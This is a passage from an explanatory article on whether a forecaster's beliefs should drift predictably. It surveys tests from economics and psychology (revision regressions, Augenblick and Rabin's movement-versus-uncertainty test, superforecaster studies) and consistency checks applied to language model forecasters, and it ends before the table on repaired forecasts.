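A related theorem, on preemptive learning, covers the changes that actually happen in a logical inductor's beliefs, not just the ones it expects. If the inductor's belief in every statement far enough down the list eventually reaches 75% or more, then for large enough n, its belief in the nth statement must already be close to 75% or higher by day n. If the prices kept rising in such a simple pattern, a trader could keep profiting by buying early and selling late.

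Both results hold only in the limit. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that someone could ruin a logical inductor's beliefs completely on day 23 and it would still be a logical inductor, so no finite record of drift can prove that a reasoner falls short of the standard. They also call their algorithm "ultimately impractical," and it is far too inefficient to use.

Even a logical inductor can rightly distrust its future belief about some statements that refer to that belief. One example is "my belief in this statement next week will be below 50%." If the inductor learned today that next week's belief would be 50% or more, it should conclude that the statement is false. Forecasting questions rarely refer to the forecaster's own beliefs, so this exception hardly affects tests of forecasting models.

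These results suggest a looser standard for a chain of thought than the theorem does. Under that standard, reasoning may move a belief a long way on any one question. Suppose a model gives 10% to the claim that a distant digit of pi is a 7, and then calculates the digit. Its belief goes to 100% about one time in ten and to zero otherwise, so it still averages 10%. A model that starts at 30% will fall by 20 points on average. It could have avoided that fall without calculating any digits, by using the fact that about a tenth of them are 7s.

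Drift during reasoning is strong evidence of a fault when it follows a simple pattern over many similar questions, but weak evidence on a handful of unfamiliar questions, where the reasoner has had no chance to learn the pattern. A model that starts each question afresh also can't learn from its earlier drift unless its developers train it on a record of it or put that record in its prompt, so the developers are better placed than the model to remove the drift.

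### Misuses of the rule

*Mistakes with Conservation of Expected Evidence* (Abram Demski, 2019) describes six mistakes, several of them Demski's own, that people sometimes make when reasoning from the principle that beliefs shouldn't drift. The principle requires only that the average update be zero, but one of the mistakes is to think that the likely direction of an update must also be unpredictable.

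Two other mistakes come from misreading the absence of an answer. The first is to assume that a test can't provide evidence for a claim unless it can also return a negative result. Demski sometimes checks whether he is dreaming by looking around and thinking carefully, and he confidently concludes that he is awake. The check never returns "dreaming," because he almost never performs it properly in a dream. Its result is still good evidence that he is awake, since he would probably get no result if he were dreaming. The opposite mistake is to treat a claim as false because the speaker can't give a reason for it. The lack of a reason should count heavily against the claim only if a speaker with good grounds would probably have been able to state them.

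Demski also used to ignore any argument from a person who had picked a side before looking for reasons. Applied strictly, that policy would mean ignoring a valid mathematical proof because its author had never tried to prove the opposite. Demski now recommends estimating how convincing a case to expect from such a person, then updating on how the actual case compares. A case that seems to support a claim but is weaker than expected should lower the listener's belief in the claim. Demski also argues, with less confidence, that the words of people who have an incentive to say a particular thing still carry some information, because one incentive rarely settles everything they say.

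The last mistake is excessive modesty, such as when someone who believes they have discovered a secret of the universe expects to abandon the belief just because most people who believe this are wrong. Demski says the rule applies to a person's detailed reasons, not just to the broad category they fall into. The small-town scientist should start from the record of other small-town scientists, but may expect their confidence to fall less after running checks that most of the others skipped.

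### When drift is still evidence of a fault

A predictable average update points to a fault in the earlier belief, the later one or both if these conditions hold:

- The reasoner still has all the information behind its earlier belief.
- It can tell what evidence it has received and whether that evidence is genuine.
- If it has only been thinking, the drift recurs over many similar questions in a pattern that it could have learned.
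- The observer averages the signed sizes of the updates, and chose the questions and groups using only information that the reasoner had at the start.

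## Tests built for human forecasters

A forecaster's average update can be zero even when the individual updates are easy to predict, so a researcher has to decide in advance where to look for a pattern. Economists have usually checked whether one upward revision tends to be followed by another. A newer test compares the amount of movement in a forecaster's beliefs with the amount of certainty the forecaster gains. Researchers developed both tests on records of human forecasts and now use them on language models too.

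### Predicting the next revision

Many economic surveys ask the same question every month, such as how high inflation will be over the next twelve months, so the answers cover a different period each time. If a forecaster says 3% in May and 4% in June, they may have changed their mind, or they may have expected higher inflation in the later period all along. Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, avoided this problem by using successive forecasts of one fixed event. Every change in such a series is a revision, and a rational forecaster's revisions should be unpredictable.

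Nordhaus called a forecast efficient if it contains all the information available when the forecaster makes it. Nobody can check that directly, because an outsider doesn't know everything the forecaster could have used. But forecasters certainly have access to their own past forecasts. *Weak efficiency* is the property that nobody can predict a forecaster's revisions from earlier revisions of the same forecast. The test is a regression, which finds the straight line that best relates one quantity to another:

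rₜ = a + b × rₜ₋₁ + noise

Here rₜ is the latest revision and rₜ₋₁ is the one before it. If the forecaster is weakly efficient, a and b are both zero. A positive b means revisions tend to continue in the same direction, and a negative b means they tend to reverse.

Nordhaus tested forecasts of the economy, energy use and oil prices, and found a positive correlation between successive revisions in 50 of 51 tests. If the true correlation had been zero, about half of the tests should have shown a negative one. Nordhaus and Durlauf (1984), in *Empirical Tests of the Rationality of Economic Forecasters*, had already examined about 1,200 revisions from 1978 to 1982 by four major forecasters and their consensus. They concluded that forecasters were slow to absorb shocks, and that the pattern was consistent with people disliking large, rapid changes.

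Suppose a forecaster gives a recession a 30% chance, and then news arrives that should raise it to 40%. To avoid looking erratic, the forecaster closes only half of the remaining gap each month. The forecast goes to 35%, 37.5% and 38.75%, in revisions of 5, 2.5 and 1.25 points. Each revision is half the last, so b is 0.5. In a real record, other news would arrive every month and blur the pattern, but it would not change b on average, because nobody can predict whether that news will raise or lower the forecast. Anyone who sees the first rise of 5 points can expect a further 5 points in total, 2.5 of them next month.

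Bakhshi, Kapetanios and Yates (2003), in *Rational expectations and fixed-event forecasts*, point out that an efficient forecast should approach the outcome along a spiky path. A smooth path usually means the forecaster is still reacting to old news. Questions about whether something will happen by a deadline are an exception, since a correct forecast can fall a little every day that it doesn't happen.

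Bakhshi and colleagues studied about 70 fund managers who forecast British inflation for Merrill Lynch. The managers forecast the inflation rate for seven Decembers, typically updating each forecast monthly for almost two years. Their average forecast was too high for six of the seven dates. But after allowing for correlations that even rational forecasts would show, Bakhshi and colleagues found no significant evidence that past revisions predicted later ones. The managers' forecasts seem to have been biased upward, but without the slow adjustment that Nordhaus found.

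Even the bias is hard to establish from seven dates. If an oil shock raises inflation just before December, all of that year's forecasts will be too low, however good they were. Twenty-three forecasts of one event therefore provide much less evidence than one forecast each of 23 unrelated events. Clements (1997), in *Evaluating the rationality of fixed-event forecasts*, showed how to make the test more powerful by pooling revisions across events when each has only a few forecasts. Pooling also matters for deadline questions, because a sample with no surprises contains only small falls in probability, which look like a forecaster adjusting too slowly.

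Clements also considered series whose revisions tend to reverse. Overreaction can cause these reversals, for example if a forecaster raises a forecast by 15 points on news that justifies a rise of 10, then lowers it by 5 the next month. Random noise in the reported numbers can also cause them, because a forecast that is too high by accident will probably be lower next time.

Clements examined the possibility that errors in one direction may hurt a forecaster more than errors in the other. A budget office that is blamed more for underestimating a deficit than for overestimating it has a reason to publish forecasts higher than it really expects. If it needs a smaller safety margin as the date approaches, its published forecasts will drift down even though its beliefs don't. A strictly proper scoring rule such as the Brier score removes this motive.

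### The outcome as the last revision

When an analyst adds the outcome to the end of a series, the last revision is the outcome minus the last forecast, which is also the forecast error. Economists usually examine this step with a regression named after Mincer and Zarnowitz (1969), in *The Evaluation of Economic Forecasts*:

outcome = α + β × forecast + noise

If forecasts are right on average at every level, α is zero and β is one. Suppose a forecaster gives half of all events a 90% chance and the rest a 10% chance, but 70% of the first group and 30% of the second happen. The line through these points has α = 0.25 and β = 0.5. The low β shows that the forecasts are too extreme.

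The regression tests the same property as the one on revisions. In this example, the last update averages −20 points from a forecast of 90% and +20 points from a forecast of 10%. Regressing these updates on the forecasts gives a slope of −40/80, or −0.5, which is β − 1. An analyst can run the same regression on any update, including one made long before the outcome, and its coefficient is the *slope on the prior*. The slope is negative when high beliefs tend to fall and low ones to rise, and positive when beliefs tend to move further in the direction they already leaned.

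*Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process* (Coibion and Gorodnichenko, 2015) combines errors and revisions in one test by regressing the forecast error on the latest revision. A positive slope means that forecasters moved in the right direction but not far enough. The forecaster who closes half the gap each month is still 5 points short after the first rise of 5, so the slope is 1. Regressing each revision on the previous one gives a slope of 0.5. Both slopes measure the same delay, because the error equals the sum of all the revisions still to come (2.5 + 1.25 + … = 5). The regression of revisions on revisions is more practical because it can be run before the outcome is known.

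Coibion and Gorodnichenko found widespread evidence of *information rigidity*, or delays in getting or absorbing news, among professional forecasters and others in the United States and elsewhere. But a group's average forecast can adjust slowly even if each member adjusts fully as soon as they read the news. Suppose news comes out that should raise everyone's forecast by 10 points. Half the group reads it in the first month, and half of the remaining members read it in each month after that. The average rises by 5 points, then 2.5, then 1.25, just like the forecast of one person who adjusts too slowly.

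Later studies tested forecasters individually. Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2020), in *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations*, found that individual forecasters typically overreact to news even though the consensus underreacts. The paper explains the difference with a model in which each forecaster has different information and exaggerates what it implies. If half of a group receives news that justifies raising a forecast by 10 points, and those people raise theirs by 12, the group's average rises by only 6.

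Fuhrer, in a 2018 paper for the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, reached the opposite conclusion about individuals. In surveys of American and European professionals and of American consumers, the most consistent finding was that respondents revised too little. So the evidence that average forecasts move too slowly is stronger than the evidence that individuals revise too much or too little. If several runs of a language model find different evidence, their average may also move too slowly, even when each run responds correctly to what it found.

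### Movement and uncertainty

Augenblick and Rabin built a different test on the idea that people should change their minds only as much as they learn. They measure *movement* as the sum of the squared changes in a belief. They measure *uncertainty* as p(1 − p), where p is the current belief. Uncertainty is 0.25 at 50%, 0.09 at 10% or 90%, and zero when the person is certain. It is also the Brier score that an honest, calibrated forecaster expects to get.

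For a rational person, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty. To see why, let p be the belief now and q the next belief, and subtract one quantity from the other:

excess movement = (q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)]

Multiplying this out and collecting terms gives

excess movement = (2p − 1)(p − q)

The person already knows p, so 2p − 1 is a fixed number. By the martingale property, the expected value of q is p, so the expected value of p − q is zero, and so is the expected excess. This holds at every step, so the expected total excess over any number of steps is also zero.

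If the series ends with the outcome, uncertainty falls to zero, so the expected total movement equals the uncertainty at the start, however the news arrives. In the earlier example of two coin tosses, the chance of two heads starts at 25%, so the uncertainty is 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875. If the first toss is tails, the belief falls to zero and the total movement is 0.0625. If it is heads, the belief rises to 50% and then goes to either 100% or zero, for a total of 0.3125. The two cases are equally likely, so the expected total movement is their average, 0.1875.

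The result depends on squaring the changes. Suppose a belief starts at 50% and is equally likely to rise or fall by one point at each step until it reaches zero or 100%. That takes 2,500 steps on average, so the belief moves an average total of 2,500 points. With ten-point steps, it takes 25 steps on average and moves 250 points. Both beliefs are rational, so there is no correct total distance. But the sum of the squared changes averages 2,500 × 0.01² = 0.25 in the first case and 25 × 0.1² = 0.25 in the second.

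The table shows the calculation for a forecaster whose belief goes from 50% to 80%, then to 40%, then to 90%.

| Step | Movement | Fall in uncertainty | Excess movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 80% | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| 80% to 40% | 0.16 | −0.08 | 0.24 |
| 40% to 90% | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Whole series | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.34 |

This forecaster moved about three times as much as the gain in certainty would justify. Most of the excess comes from the second step, when the forecaster gave up a fairly confident belief and became less certain. In general, moving toward 50% adds to the excess, and moving away from 50% reduces it.

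To apply this test to forecasts of a quantity such as inflation, the researcher needs to know both the person's best guesses and how uncertain they were, measured by the variance of the outcomes they thought possible. Augenblick and Rabin prove that any series of best guesses, however wild, could be very likely for some rational person, because the person may have seen a small chance of an enormous change in the other direction. Some surveys ask forecasters how uncertain they are. Clements, Rich and Tracy (2024), in *An Investigation into the Uncertainty Revision Process of Professional Forecasters*, found strong evidence that professionals' stated uncertainty falls as the date approaches, as it should if they are learning. For a yes-or-no question, the probability is enough because it determines the variance.

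### From one series to many

The forecaster in the table may have made no mistake, because the news may really have favored one outcome and then the other. The identity holds only on average, and individual series vary widely around it.

A single series can still be evidence of excess movement if it moves far enough. A rational belief that starts at 50% has an expected total movement of 0.25 by the time the outcome is known. Movement is never negative, so the total can't exceed 5 more than 5% of the time, or the average would be above 0.25. Augenblick and Rabin use a more detailed argument to lower this cutoff to about 2.07, and their numerical work suggests that the true cutoff is near 1.31. The series in the table has a total of 0.50 so far. If the event happens, the total rises to 0.51. It reaches 1.31 only if the event doesn't happen and the belief falls from 90% to zero.

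A single series of forecasts can't establish that a forecaster's beliefs move too little. Suppose the politician from earlier, who loses after any gaffe, has a 50% chance of getting through the next 100 days without one. If there is no gaffe, a rational observer's belief rises from 50% to 100% in steps of well under a percentage point, and its total movement is only about 0.003. If there is a gaffe, the belief drops to zero from somewhere above 50%, and total movement averages about 0.5. The average across the two cases is 0.25.

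With many series, these differences average out. Augenblick and Rabin calculate the excess for every step in the data, then use a standard statistical test of whether the mean differs from zero. They advise against this test unless total movement in the data is at least 3. For example, a researcher with only the winning politician's series would see 99 tiny changes, all suggesting too little movement, and could easily mistake them for strong evidence. Augenblick and Rabin also divide average movement by the average fall in uncertainty to get a ratio that can be compared across data sets. A ratio of 1.2 means 20% too much movement.

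The researcher doesn't need to see every change of mind. If a forecaster thinks about a question daily but reports a belief only once a week, the weekly beliefs should still satisfy the identity.

### What can cause too much or too little movement

Augenblick and Rabin link the sign of the excess to four common biases. Their model uses odds, which are the probability of yes divided by the probability of no. Under Bayes' rule, the new odds equal the old odds multiplied by a number for the strength of the evidence. A biased person gives too much or too little weight to one of these two factors:

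new odds = (old odds)^α × (strength of evidence)^β

Under Bayes' rule, α and β both equal 1. A person with α below 1 gives too little weight to what they already believed, which psychologists call *base-rate neglect*. A person with α above 1 gives it too much weight, which Augenblick and Rabin treat as a form of *confirmation bias*. A person overreacts to new evidence if β is above 1 and underreacts if it is below 1.

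The table shows how each bias affects someone who correctly starts at 20% and then gets a signal that is right 80% of the time. The signal points to yes 32% of the time. Each biased case halves or doubles one weight.

| | Belief after a "no" signal | Belief after a "yes" signal | Average belief | Excess movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule | 5.9% | 50% | 20% | 0 |
| Base-rate neglect (α = 0.5) | 11.1% | 66.7% | 28.9% | +0.053 |
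| Overreaction (β = 2) | 1.5% | 80% | 26.6% | +0.040 |
| Underreaction (β = 0.5) | 11.1% | 33.3% | 18.2% | −0.011 |
| Confirmation bias (α = 2) | 1.5% | 20% | 7.4% | −0.075 |

The sign alone can't distinguish base-rate neglect from overreaction, or confirmation bias from underreaction. In the long run, base-rate neglect leaves a person less certain than they should be, while overreaction leaves them too certain. But to see this difference, a researcher has to know what a rational person would have believed after the same evidence, which is rarely possible outside a laboratory.

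A positive excess can also come from a bad starting point. Suppose a forecaster starts at 90% when the evidence supports only 50%, then corrects to 60%. The excess for this step is 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24, even though the forecaster should have moved further. The test shows that the beliefs are faulty, but a positive excess doesn't always mean that smaller updates would have been better.

The sign may also depend on whether the researcher adds the outcome to the series. Without the outcome, someone with strong confirmation bias drifts smoothly toward certainty, which counts as too little movement. But if that person goes from 50% to 95% on an event that has only an even chance, adding the outcome means either a small rise to 100% or a fall to 0%. The average movement in that last step is about 0.45, already well above the 0.25 that a rational person would expect for the whole series.

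### What each test can detect

The movement test is similar to the slope on the prior. The formula (2p − 1)(p − q) weights each update by how far the prior was from 50%, while the regression weights it by how far the prior was from the sample's average prior. If the priors average 50%, too much movement always corresponds to a negative slope, and too little movement to a positive one.

The slope test and the movement test can disagree when most of the priors lie on the same side of 50%. Suppose a forecaster gives half of all events a 70% chance and the other half 90%, and the forecasts in each group later fall by 10 points on average. The slope on the prior is zero because the fall is the same at both levels. The average excess movement is 0.06, so the movement test can detect the drift. This matters for real forecasting questions because most of the events in them never happen, so sensible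 priors are often low.

The movement test can also reveal swings between the first belief and the last. If a belief goes from 60% to 90%, then to 30% and back to 60%, a regression that compares only the first and last beliefs shows no update, but the total movement is 0.54 with no fall in uncertainty. A regression on the prior at every step could also detect these swings, but researchers who record only a prior and a final answer don't have the data for it.

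However, the movement test cannot detect predictable updates that start from 50%, where 2p − 1 is zero. A forecaster who always goes from 50% to 75% breaks the martingale property, but the excess for that step is zero. The test also fails to detect a forecaster who adds 10 points to every forecast if half of them start at 30% and half at 70%, because the positive and negative excesses cancel. The slope on the prior is also zero in this case, and only the plain average update shows the drift.

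Augenblick and Rabin compared three tests on simulated data sets, each with 100 series of beliefs. In each series, a person started at 50% (60% in the table's last row) and received a long run of signals that were each right 75% of the time. The table shows how often each test detected the fault.

| Fault | Average update | Latest revision regressed on the last | Excess movement |
|---|---|---|---|
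| Underreaction (β = 0.85) | 8% | 14% | 63% |
| Overreaction (β = 1.2) | 3% | 14% | 62% |
| Base-rate neglect (α = 0.95) | 3% | 24% | 70% |
| Confirmation bias (α = 1.2) | 10% | 87% | 100% |
| Wrong prior (60% instead of 50%) | 52% | 6% | 6% |

A result near 5% is no better than the rate of false alarms. The movement test did best on all four biases, partly because it measures movement toward or away from 50%, and each bias pushes beliefs one way or the other. It was no use for detecting a wrong prior. Augenblick and Rabin acknowledge that the regression on past revisions would probably do better with a forecaster who overreacts to each piece of news and corrects the mistake in the next period.

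A calibration check can miss faults that the movement test detects easily. The forecaster from earlier who remembers only the latest signal is perfectly calibrated, but keeps jumping between 75% and 25% without becoming more certain. The average excess movement is about 0.09 at every step.

### Results for people, an algorithm and a market

Augenblick and Rabin first applied the test to 3,408 volunteers who forecast 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. With the outcomes included, the volunteers' beliefs moved 20% more than their uncertainty fell, and 64% of the volunteers showed some excess movement. Noise in the reports could explain this excess on its own only if it had a standard deviation of about 13 points for a belief near 50%, which Augenblick and Rabin consider implausible.

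The excess also seems to be a lasting trait. Among people who made an above-average number of forecasts, a person's excess in the first half of the year had a correlation of 0.71 with their excess in the second half. A rational forecaster's excess in one period shouldn't predict their excess in the next.

Their second data set came from FanGraphs, a baseball website that updates each team's chance of winning after every play. In one 2008 game, a game-tying home run in the eighth inning raised a team's chance from 26.8% to 59.6%. Over 11,753 games, the probabilities moved 7% less than the fall in uncertainty. FanGraphs' algorithm looks up how often teams won from similar situations over roughly the previous ten years. Baseball may have changed during that time, making leads safer than the old games suggest. The algorithm may also leave out details it used a moment earlier, since it uses only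 the current situation. Augenblick and Rabin note that it is still well calibrated.

The third set contained betting odds from Betfair, a British exchange, for more than 286,000 sporting contests while they were being played. Read as probabilities, the odds moved 4.6% too much. Excluding the smallest trades cut the excess to 1.2%, which suggests that much of it was trading noise. The market came much closer to the rational standard than the individual volunteers did, but its near-perfect average combined overreaction early in a contest with underreaction late. A researcher with enough data should therefore calculate the excess separately for different stages.

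Brown and Chan (2025) found a much larger excess in *How Much Can I Make?*, a study of Americans' wage expectations. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York asks people up to three times, four months apart, how likely various salaries are for the best job offer they might get in the next four months. Among 2,459 respondents, beliefs moved more than five times as much as uncertainty fell.

This result is harder to interpret than the others because each survey asks about a new period. The comparison works only if the kinds of offers a person can expect stay much the same, so Brown and Chan left out people who had moved to another state. Most respondents also weren't looking for a job and had received no offers since the previous survey. People who learn little should barely change their answers, so even moderate noise can produce a high ratio. But Brown and Chan's simulations suggest that noise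 alone is unlikely to explain a ratio this high.

### How skilled forecasters revise

Accurate forecasters tend to make small, frequent revisions. *Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020) studied 515 people who forecast 481 questions between 2011 and 2015 for the Good Judgment Project, the research team that first identified superforecasters. A typical participant made an initial forecast and one revision, with an average change of 20 points. Superforecasters made about five forecasts per question, with an average change of 11 points.

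To check that these habits predict accuracy, Atanasov and colleagues measured how people revised on half of the questions and scored them on the other half. They used a version of the Brier score in which lower is better and a constant 50% forecast scores 0.5. People who made small, frequent revisions scored 0.292, and people who made large, infrequent ones scored 0.432. How a person revises is also a stable trait. The average size of a person's revisions on one half of the questions correlated at 0.79 with the average size on the other half, slightly higher than the 0.75 for accuracy. An employer could therefore use revisions to judge a new forecaster before any outcomes are known.

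The two habits help for different reasons. People who made small revisions had better first forecasts and didn't need to change them much. People who revised often were no better at the start, but their last forecasts were more accurate. They also logged in more often and clicked on more news. People who deliberately re-entered the same number tended to be slightly less accurate, so visiting a question often doesn't help if the forecaster never changes the forecast.

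Atanasov and colleagues also applied the movement test. People whose average change was below 19 points had an average excess of 0.006 per question, which was not clearly different from zero (p = 0.06). For those with larger changes, the excess was 0.074. In a simulation, shrinking everyone's revisions by up to 30% made the final forecasts as much as 4% worse, even though the excess seems to suggest that forecasters should make smaller revisions. Enlarging the revisions by 20% to 30% improved the forecasts by 0.3%. About 65% of the participants would have done better with larger revisions, including many of those who already made small ones.

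Poor first forecasts could explain both results, since someone correcting a poor first forecast can show excess movement even while moving too little. People who made large revisions were also less accurate from the start, which fits this explanation.

The project's training may have worked partly by improving those first forecasts. About half of the participants, chosen at random, took a one-hour course that taught them to start from how often similar events had happened, combine sources and update on new information. The course included no advice to make small revisions, but trained participants' revisions were 12% smaller on average than those of untrained participants. Atanasov and colleagues estimate that these smaller revisions account for 29% of the course's effect on accuracy.

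## Checking a model's conditional forecasts against each other

Tests of revisions need a record of how a forecaster's beliefs changed as news arrived. With a language model, a researcher doesn't have to wait for news, and can instead ask what the model would believe if some event happened and what it would believe if the event didn't. Conservation of expected evidence requires the average of those two answers, weighted by the probabilities the model gives to the event happening and not happening, to equal its current belief.

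Suppose P is a rate cut by June and Q is a rise in unemployment in May. In four separate conversations, a model gives these answers:

- 30% for P
- 50% for Q
- 60% for P if Q happens
- 20% for P if Q doesn't happen

The last two answers average 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.40, so by the model's own probabilities, its forecast of a rate cut will rise by an average of ten points once the unemployment figure comes out. The check doesn't show which answer is wrong, because raising the first to 40%, lowering the second to 25% or lowering the third to 40% would each remove the mismatch.

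### Turning conflicts into a score

In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) looked for contradictions in models' answers on tasks where the answers are hard to check. A chess engine gave opposite evaluations of equivalent positions. GPT-4 forecast that sports records would both improve and worsen over time, although a record can't get worse. A model making bail decisions granted one defendant bail only after the researchers added a felony to the defendant's criminal record.

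Two of the same researchers, Paleka and Sudhir, led a larger study of forecasting with other colleagues, *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024). It used 242 questions from the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold and 1,000 that a model had written from news articles. GPT-4o combined these into sets of logically related questions. It rated how relevant the questions in each pair were to each other, to avoid joining unconnected topics, and rejected sets with the wrong logical structure. Some of the surviving pairs were still only loosely related. For example, one set, from a further group of questions about events up to 2028, includes the question of whether the space industry's annual revenue will exceed $1 trillion, given that the Democrats do or don't win the House in 2026.

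The forecasters answered every question in a set separately. All were models from 2024, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-mini, so their failure rates are now mainly of historical interest, but the scoring methods are still in use.

Answers are never perfectly consistent, so a researcher needs to decide how large a mismatch counts as a failure. The *arbitrage measure* treats the answers as prices in a betting market and calculates the profit that a trader could guarantee whatever happens. The market's prices move as the trader bets, which keeps the profit finite. A trader who moves an event's price from p to p′ gains log(p′/p) if the event happens and log((1 − p′)/(1 − p)) if it doesn't. For a statement with probability a and its opposite with probability b, the guaranteed profit is

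−2 log(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b))

If a model gives 50% to a statement and 60% to its opposite, the trader's guaranteed profit is about 0.01, which Paleka and colleagues chose as the threshold for failure. If it gives them 89% and 1%, the total is also ten points away from 100%, but the profit is 0.057 because the measure penalizes inconsistency more heavily when probabilities are near 0% or 100%. In the rate-cut example, the trader does best by moving P to 34.8%, Q to 47.8% and the two conditional answers to 54.6% and 16.7%. These new prices are consistent with each other and guarantee a profit of 0.011, so the model narrowly fails.

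The *frequentist measure* compares a model's mismatch with the sampling error of an ideal forecaster who simulates the world 400 times and reports how often each event occurred. This forecaster's answers would be slightly inconsistent by chance. A model fails if its mismatch is larger than 99% of those the ideal forecaster would produce. In the rate-cut example, the cutoff is about 7.6 points, so a model with a ten-point mismatch fails this test too.

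The table lists the ten checks, how often o1-mini failed each one by the arbitrage measure, and how strongly violations correlated with Brier scores across all the forecasters. In each pair of numbers, the first is for platform questions and the second is for news questions. A positive correlation means that less consistent forecasters tended to be less accurate.

| Check | What must hold | o1-mini failures | Correlation with Brier score |
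|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P and not-P add up to 100% | 58%, 52% | 0.60, −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | Two wordings of P get the same answer | 56%, 53% | 0.57, 0.13 |
| Consequence | If P implies Q, P is no likelier than Q | 27%, 18% | 0.51, 0.21 |
| And-or | P plus Q equals "P or Q" plus "P and Q" | 65%, 57% | 0.20, 0.02 |
| And | "P and Q" is no likelier than P or Q alone, and at least P + Q − 100% | 24%, 23% | 0.68, 0.54 |
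| Or | "P or Q" is at least as likely as each alone, and at most their sum | 48%, 48% | 0.14, −0.24 |
| But | "P or Q" equals P plus "Q but not P" | 60%, 63% | 0.20, 0.63 |
| Conditional | P times "Q given P" equals "P and Q" | 41%, 66% | 0.92, 0.71 |
| Double conditional | The same rule for three events | 30%, 54% | 0.78, 0.75 |
| Expected evidence | P equals the average of "P given Q" and "P given not-Q," weighted by the chance of each | 47%, 45% | 0.20, −0.11 |

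By the frequentist measure, o1-mini failed the expected-evidence check even more often, on 69% of the platform sets and 63% of the news sets.

These failures don't show that o1-mini expected its forecasts to drift in a particular direction. Neither measure records whether the implied change is a rise or a fall, and if the two are equally common, the average change could be zero. Many failures may also come from instability, since o1-mini gave noticeably different answers to two wordings of the same question more than half the time. If the model's underlying beliefs in the rate-cut example were consistent but each of its four answers contained an independent random error with a standard deviation of ten points, the answers would be inconsistent by at least ten points about 44% of the time.

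### A weak guide to accuracy

Under the arbitrage measure, the expected-evidence check barely predicted which forecasters were accurate, while the simpler conditional check predicted this very well. One likely reason is that a forecaster can pass the expected-evidence check without thinking about how the events are related. If it gives P a 30% chance, and still gives 30% when told to assume Q and when told to assume not-Q, it passes whatever probability it gives Q. A forecaster that always answers 50% also passes, but it fails the conditional check badly, because it gives "P and Q" a 50% chance when its other answers imply 25% (50% times 50%).

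The results for GPT-4o-mini, a weaker model than o1-mini, fit this explanation. On news questions, it failed the expected-evidence check less often than o1-mini (27% versus 45%) but failed the conditional check more often (88% versus 66%).

Errors can also cancel in the expected-evidence check. If Q has a 50% chance, conditional answers of 60% and 20% average to 40%, and so do answers of 75% and 5%, so the check can't detect a model that greatly exaggerates how much Q matters.

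The low correlation may also be partly due to chance. At most 14 forecasters entered each comparison, and several were the same model with and without written reasoning. On platform questions, the correlation was 0.77 by the frequentist measure but only 0.20 by the arbitrage measure, even though both measures used the same answers. Even the high correlations are somewhat weaker evidence than they appear, since better models tend to do better at everything. The models' error rates on a general knowledge exam correlated with their Brier scores at 0.55 on platform questions and 0.38 on news questions, not far below the 0.62 and 0.49 for all ten checks combined.

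### Newer models

*Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) is the closest successor to the expected-evidence check. It tests seven recent models on puzzles with exact answers. In one kind of puzzle, the model reads reports about a claim, along with each source's past record. In separate conversations, it then estimates the chance that the claim is true, the chance that a particular source is careful, the chance that the claim is true if that source is careful, and the chance that it is true if the source is careless. These four answers have to fit together in the same way as the four about the rate cut, with the source's carefulness as Q.

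The two most consistent models, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, gave direct answers that differed from those implied by their other estimates by an average of 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points, respectively. Claude Haiku 5.5, the least consistent of the seven, had an average mismatch equivalent to about nine points for a belief near 50%. Almost all of the mismatch came from puzzles that described the evidence in words or linked several claims. When a puzzle was a plain calculation, every model's answers nearly matched.

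Potash also asked some of the questions in three different wordings to separate instability from lasting contradictions. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 had the same average mismatch, but most of GLM's changed with the wording, so averaging several answers would reduce it. Much of Gemini's remained in every wording. The lasting mismatches mostly varied in direction from puzzle to puzzle, and any overall lean was small. Haiku's direct answers were slightly higher than its conditional answers implied, so its forecasts should move down on average, and Gemini's were slightly lower.

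In other studies, contradictions largely disappeared when the model could see all the related questions at once. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, tested whether three models' forecasts on ForecastBench questions followed simple rules, such as that the probabilities of all possible outcomes must add up to 100%. When they asked each question in a new conversation, most models broke most of the rules more than half the time. When they asked the questions in one conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro broke a rule in three of 30 cases and Gemma 4 in one. They counted even tiny mismatches as violations, because a bettor can exploit them.

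The models evidently know the rules but form somewhat different beliefs about the world in each conversation. This may be why their separately stated conditional forecasts are often inconsistent, although Filbry and colleagues didn't test conditional forecasts. Asking all four expected-evidence questions in one conversation would probably produce fewer failures, but the model could pass by calculating the last answer from the other three. The result would then be weak evidence about the answers it gives when asked only one of the questions.

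Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, found the same effect with stock returns. They divided the next day's possible return into four ranges and asked 15 models for the probability of every combination of ranges, for a total of 14 questions per stock. They calculated the largest profit a bettor could guarantee for each dollar staked. This profit equals the smallest change that would make the answers consistent, measured by the answer that has to move furthest. The average was about 0.2 percentage points for GPT-OSS-120B, the most consistent model, and about 20 for Mistral Small 3.2. Putting all 14 questions in one prompt reduced GPT-OSS-120B's inconsistency almost to the level of rounding error.

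Random variation explains little of that model's inconsistency, since 95% of its answers were identical in all five runs. Small changes in context had a much larger effect. Andrews and Sarkar added irrelevant notes to the prompt, including one saying that the user's phone battery was at 70%, and most of these notes significantly increased the inconsistency. A real news headline about the company also increased it.

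These newer studies found a stronger link between consistency and accuracy than the original expected-evidence check did. Across the 15 models, the rank correlation between inconsistency and Brier score was 0.91, although all the Brier scores fell between 0.197 and 0.216. Potash also found a link within each model. When a model's answers disagreed widely, its direct answer was on average 2.2 to 4.8 times as far from the truth as when they nearly matched. Some link is inevitable, because if two routes to the same probability give very different results, at least one result must be far from the truth. A developer can still use a large mismatch as a warning about a particular answer before the outcome is known.

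### Repairing the forecasts

The arbitrage measure also produces a set of consistent prices, which might be used to improve a forecaster. Paleka and colleagues built a system that generates questions related to the original one, asks the model all of them, and then replaces its original answer with the trader's price. In the rate-cut example, the forecast would go from 30% to 34.8%. The system can repeat this several times, either by repairing the related answers first or by adding new questions.

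They tried it on GPT-4o-mini. The table shows the results on news questions after four rounds.

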